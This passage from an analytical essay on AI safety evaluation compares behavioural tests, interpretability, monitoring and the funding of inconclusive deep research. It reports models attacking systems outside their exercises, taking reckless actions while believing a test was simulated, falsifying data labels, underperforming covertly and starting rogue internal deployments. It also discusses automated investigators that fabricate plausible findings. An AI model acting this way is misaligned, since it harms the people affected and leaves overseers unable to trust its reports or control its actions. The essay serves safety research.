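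A suitable behavioural test could have revealed the problem before release. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When it built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often the models would act this way in ordinary exercises, because the investigator model was trying to provoke misconduct. The models also correctly believed that the test was a simulation. But researchers don't need a deep method to find behaviour this common once somebody has thought of the right scenario.

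AISI also used the recent incidents to design a test for Astra. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulated runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI had run its own honeypot test, in which Astra never attacked the off-limits systems. These two cheap checks tested for similar behaviour but gave quite different impressions of the same model, which is a good reason to run more varied behavioural tests.

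Running the same test many more times can also help. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A test with 100 runs would have missed this about 84% of the time.

Anthropic's tests gave one hint about Mythos 5, but it was too weak to change which version the company released. Anthropic had trained one version on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, rewarding it only for accepting this, and a second version without several sets of these tasks. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 (lower is better), the released model averaged about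 4.1, and a version with more of this training averaged 2.8.

More precise behavioural testing might have changed that decision. Anthropic also had weak evidence that the extra training made the model lazy, and it says it has since given alignment more priority over usability. It did not mention the cost or failure rate of deep methods when explaining the choice.

### METR's view of the remaining risk

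In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, which Anthropic had raised but still called "low". METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

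METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring mostly means reading what models write and do, so at least part of the weakness is in cheap methods, which Anthropic could improve without advances in interpretability.

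Based on the review, premise 5 applies more to the near future than to the present. Labs can measure a model's capabilities reasonably well with behavioural tests, and for now those capabilities are limited enough to support the conclusion that catastrophic risk is low. As models improve, this argument will weaken, and labs will need better evidence about what their models are inclined to do. That evidence is hard to get from behaviour alone because models can recognise when they are being evaluated and can deliberately underperform.

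### Interpretability can miss deception too

A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model's internal processes are much harder to fake than its outputs. Nanda once accepted a strong version of this argument, that only interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he rejected it, saying that neither behavioural tests nor interpretability can meet that standard. Interpretability tools produce errors, and superposition makes a model's activations hard to separate into concepts. Researchers who find no sign of deception can't be sure they haven't missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to be confident.

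Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 99% of deceptive replies but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million replies, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Nanda wrote that he would be shocked if probes allowed more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

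One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Nanda agreed that a stricter definition of understanding might make this possible but doubted it was achievable. With current methods, a supposedly understood part can still carry information that nobody has explained.

If a dangerous model behaves like a safe one throughout testing, behavioural tests can't tell them apart, but a difference in their activations might. Nanda favours a mix of safeguards in which interpretability only has to catch some of the problems that other methods miss. Steering did this for Sonnet 4.5, but the white-box tools contributed much less to the investigation of Mythos 5.

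### Which method could have found each failure

The table sorts the main cases by the method that could plausibly have found them earlier, or could find them in future.

| Failure or weakness | How it came to light | Most plausible way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises left connected to the internet | Anthropic's search of its transcripts | Routine engineering checks |
| Mythos 5's reckless actions in a supposed simulation | The incidents themselves | Longer behavioural tests with impossible tasks |
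| Astra's attacks outside an exercise | AISI's simulated test | More varied behavioural tests |
| Astra's rare falsified labels | Apollo's 10,000 runs | Behavioural tests with many runs |
| Sonnet 4.5's partial dependence on recognising tests | Suppressing test-related activations | Quick white-box tests, supported by realistic replays |
| Whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real | Still unresolved | Better white-box methods, if they become reliable |
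| Covert underperformance | OpenAI's instructions to Astra | No proven method |

Engineering checks or better behavioural tests could plausibly have found the problems in the first four rows. Longer behavioural tests could take many hours, since the runs that led to Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, but they would extend what labs already do. Only the last three rows give much support to premise 5, and the clearest success among them came from a quick white-box technique.

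This list probably understates what deep methods could add, because it includes only problems that somebody has found or deliberately produced. It would omit any flaw that only a deep method could reveal if nobody had used that method. Auditing games avoid this bias because the researchers plant the problem and can count how often investigators miss it. In Anthropic's game with a hidden motive, investigators without the training data usually missed the motive even with a natural language autoencoder.

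## Ways to make inconclusive work affordable

Even with a natural language autoencoder, the investigators in Anthropic's auditing game found the hidden motive only about one time in seven. A lab that wants such discoveries has to support the failed attempts too. Those attempts use chips, staff time and the weeks before a launch, and they may leave a team with nothing to show its managers. Labs and outside researchers have tried or proposed several remedies, which reduce different parts of this burden.

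### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A lab can set a budget aside before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, so that researchers don't have to compete with product teams every time they need chips. OpenAI publicly tried this in July 2023, when it formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all of humanity combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

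Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work, the team never got close to 20%. It had a share of the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more between reviews. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, but in a later letter it described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, which would let it count work outside the team.

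The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years with most of the promised compute in the fourth. The pledge also referred to a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's overall compute had doubled every year, 5% of the July 2023 amount would have been about 0.6% of the company's compute by the fourth year, so OpenAI could have kept that version of its promise while the team's share shrank.

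Jan Leike, who co-led the team and resigned in May 2024, blamed the shortage of chips on the company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn's sources said that the other leader, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips, and that he took no part in directing the team after he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, though another said it had existed from the start. Kahn does not report that anyone refused the team chips because its earlier projects had failed.

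After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work for future ones. This is one of the few public signs of a lab's leaders turning towards quick tests just as they closed a long-term research team. But Leike's account suggests that the team's chips went to products, and nobody Kahn spoke to said that they went to tests.

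Quarterly budgets suit this kind of research badly, even when executives support it. The imaginary lab can fit three 30-day studies into a quarter if it runs them one after another. If each has a 20% chance of giving an answer, the team will reach its next budget review without one about half the time. It would need 11 studies, which would take most of a year, to have a better than 90% chance of at least one answer.

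Anthropic seems to have been patient with inconclusive work without a public formula for funding it. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the company had funded interpretability for about four years without commercial value. The main objection to budgets set aside in advance is that they last only as long as someone powerful wants them to. Even public funders can redirect money, as Britain's ARIA did when it moved £18 million from AI research to proof tools. A better pledge would state an amount that outsiders could measure and let someone outside the company check it.

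### Stopping early and publishing failures

Staged funding lowers the cost of a failure by ending the project as soon as it misses an agreed milestone. Suppose the imaginary lab splits its 30-day study into three ten-day stages, and each must succeed before the next can begin. If the stages have success rates of 40%, 62.5% and 80%, the whole study still gives an answer 20% of the time, but its average length falls:

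average length = 10 + 0.4 × 10 + (0.4 × 0.625) × 10 = 16.5 days

An answer now takes 82.5 days of work on average, down from 150. If the lab leaves the riskiest stage until last, the average study takes 23 days and an answer takes 115. In a proof, doing the riskiest stage first would mean starting with the operation most likely to break the invariant.

In this example, stopping early never ends a study that would have succeeded, but a two-week limit on exploration sometimes would. Real milestones are less reliable. A funder who released more money whenever reconstruction scores improved would have kept paying through the six months in which Google DeepMind learned little from its sparse autoencoders. Staging also helps little with a launch deadline. If the first stage fails on day 10 of a 30-day window, the lab has only 20 days left, too few for another 30-day study.

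Labs do work in stages when a failure could do serious damage. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs gave it more evidence that the model was aligned and the safeguards worked. There is less evidence about staging in deep safety research, and no lab appears to have compared staged projects with ordinary ones.

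Publishing null results helps other researchers avoid repeating failed attempts. The best example from a lab is the Google DeepMind team's report that its sparse autoencoders did worse than an ordinary probe at recognising harmful requests. The result contributed to the team's decision to give this research lower priority, but it had limited effect elsewhere. Later in 2025, Anthropic still used features from sparse autoencoders to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, and learned something important about the model.

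Anthropic was probably right not to judge the whole method by this result. A report of a failure is most useful when it describes the task and the comparison precisely enough for readers to judge whether their own problem is different. Google DeepMind's report did this, which is one reason the failure was worth publishing.

A lab that publishes a failed study bears the embarrassment, while its competitors save the time of repeating it. A lab can also publish only the failures that make it look careful. Medical researchers reduce this kind of selective publication by registering trials before they know the results. Labs could register deep studies the same way, giving confidential entries to an outside auditor when the details are sensitive.

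### Assessments on their own calendar

If no launch depends on an assessment, the assessor can leave a question open and return to it later. METR tried this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission.

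Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

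Four weeks is about twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Using the time between assessments could help more. If a lab assessed its risks every six months and kept working in between, it could run six of the imaginary lab's deep studies and would have a 74% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic already writes risk reports every three to six months, so it could plan slow studies around those reports instead of around launches.

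The companies also accepted more independence than before. They had no right to approve the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier evaluation reports had needed company approval. But any company could redact its non-public information, or leave silently before approving its release, in which case the public might never have learned that it took part. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies. So although the pilot made it easier to take time over a question, a company could still hide an unwelcome answer almost as easily as before.

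One objection to assessing companies on a fixed schedule is that their models change between assessments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance in depth, conduct extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

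Under such a scheme, a deep study would be due when an earlier finding expired, which might not be the day of a launch. The time researchers had would depend on what the earlier finding was about. A finding about a training process could remain valid for several models, while one about a single snapshot might expire after the next round of training. Labs would therefore benefit more from slow studies of their training methods than from slow studies of one model.

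Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, so they want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund the research needed to reach them.

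The levels could make incomplete work less awkward to report. An auditor who finishes a level 2 audit has completed a recognised piece of work with known limits, even if the deepest questions remain open. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the risk that auditing becomes a box-ticking exercise. An auditor could then reward companies for completing whatever the lower levels require. But they also want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, so an audit like this could have checked OpenAI's 20% pledge.

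Anthropic has begun to loosen the time limit in another way. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could examine training processes as well as finished models. This work had started by late November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Evaluators who stay all year don't have to abandon a slow question when a two-week slot ends, though they may become reluctant to criticise people they work beside.

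### Slower releases

Amodei also announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's main stated reason was to gain time to improve the security protecting the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to safety work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

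Slowing down moves the deadline back, so missing the original one does less harm. Amodei argued in September that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, OpenAI's Superalignment team had much less to study than a similar team would have today.

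A pretraining delay gives researchers time with existing models but not with the new one, which doesn't exist yet. Two other measures apply once a model exists. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants legislation to set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days initially. The table shows how many of the imaginary lab's 30-day studies a single team could complete in each period, working on one at a time.

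| Time available | Deep studies that fit | Chance of at least one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 0 | 0% |
| Six-week delay | 1 | 20% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2–3 | 36–49% |
| Six months between assessments | 6 | 74% |

By this arithmetic, the extra staff matter more than the extra weeks. A hundred people working for six weeks provide nearly 12 person-years, more than half the effort that went into the seL4 proof. If they split into 20 teams that each made one independent attempt with a 20% chance of success, the lab could expect about four answers. The staff probably won't spend all their time this way, because securing the weights is a large job and much alignment work involves improving training.

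Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. This suits a deep study better, because researchers can examine a finished model with no public launch date to meet. But it wouldn't help with a decision to use the model inside the company, which might come first.

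The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that the pretraining delay will slow dangerous capabilities much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median effect of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this model-based estimate is slightly too low. Keeping the 14-day waiting period throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day period would delay it by about two months.

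These estimates measure only how much later the danger arrives, so they leave out what researchers learn in the meantime. Six weeks of good research could be worth far more than three days of delay. But deep methods that need years to mature would gain very little time, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Outsiders also need to know whether a slowdown is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer that. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, discussed earlier slowdowns with Fortune (2026). He said the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies had to use the time to build serious preventative controls.

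If lack of time holds deep work back, a slowdown should lead to more of it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It used the pause to strengthen and red-team its research environments and to expand monitoring. This is only weak evidence against lack of time as the main obstacle, because any company would fix its security first after a break-in. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its own delay, so how it uses the six weeks will be more informative. "The quality of its alignment" could cover anything from better training data to years-long research, and no one outside Anthropic can tell which until it reports what the 100 people did.

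### When models do the research

Automation reduces spending on staff time, which probably makes up a larger share of the cost of deep work than of cheap checks. In behavioural audits, models already write most of the conversations and score the results, so less human work is left to automate. The xv6 project suggests that AI agents can replace most of the expert labour in a formal proof.

Models could also choose and run experiments. Suppose one did this three times as fast as the imaginary lab's staff. The whole study wouldn't finish three times sooner, because the saving would apply only to the part that consists of choosing and running experiments. If that part is a share s of the 30-day study, then

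new length = 30 × (1 − s + s/3)

If s were 50%, the study would take 20 days. The lab could fit two studies into its release window only if s were at least 75%, which would raise its chance of getting an answer from 20% to 36%.

Making cheap checks three times as fast would help less. The lab could run 45 of them instead of 15, but if they overlapped as much as the nine judge models Kohli studied, they would be worth only 2.5 independent checks instead of 2.3. So automation probably favours deep work, even if it speeds up both kinds of method equally. If labs still don't do much more deep work as it gets cheaper, the performance explanation will look stronger.

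Speed helps only if the model chooses good experiments, and it is hard to tell whether a model has good judgement in safety research. Anthropic has published a benchmark, TASTE, that tests whether models can judge safety research proposals. It has 92 pairs of proposals, labelled according to the preferences of experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time. If a model agreed with the labels less often than that, its judgement might be worse than people's or better, and it would be impossible to tell which from the score alone.

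OpenAI already relies on models for much of its monitoring. Classifiers read a model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which suggests that it will devote a lot of computing power to safety work when the work runs continuously and the danger is obvious. The figure isn't comparable with the 20% in the Superalignment pledge, which referred to all the computing power OpenAI had secured.

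OpenAI also decided beforehand what to do if an investigation is inconclusive. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because inconclusive investigations interrupt work, the company has a reason to fund better ones. Anthropic, by contrast, launched Mythos 5.1 after its influence-campaign test was inconclusive. Applying OpenAI's rule to launches would be much more expensive, and it might tempt a lab to stop asking questions it couldn't answer.

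Letting a model do the checking creates two further problems. A company may train the checker and the model under study in similar ways, giving them the same blind spots, and a deep study is worth doing only if it fails in different ways from the cheap checks. Automated investigators may also fail to report that they found nothing, which is a risk in any set-up that produces a report on every attempt, as Anthropic's auditing game does.

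The imaginary lab can show how much this matters. Its deep study gives an answer 20% of the time, and a bad answer has a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose a model takes over the study and, in the other 80% of cases, writes a plausible report instead of admitting that it has no answer. Suppose also that 4% of these empty reports describe a serious problem, whether or not the model under study is safe. The likelihood ratio of a bad report is then

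(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.192 / 0.04 = 4.8

The lab needs a ratio of at least 5.4 to stop a release, so a bad report alone could no longer stop one. Automation would have made the study cheaper but useless for the release decision. To guard against this, researchers can test the investigator on some models with planted faults and others without, and measure how often it reports a problem that isn't there or fails to say that it couldn't tell.
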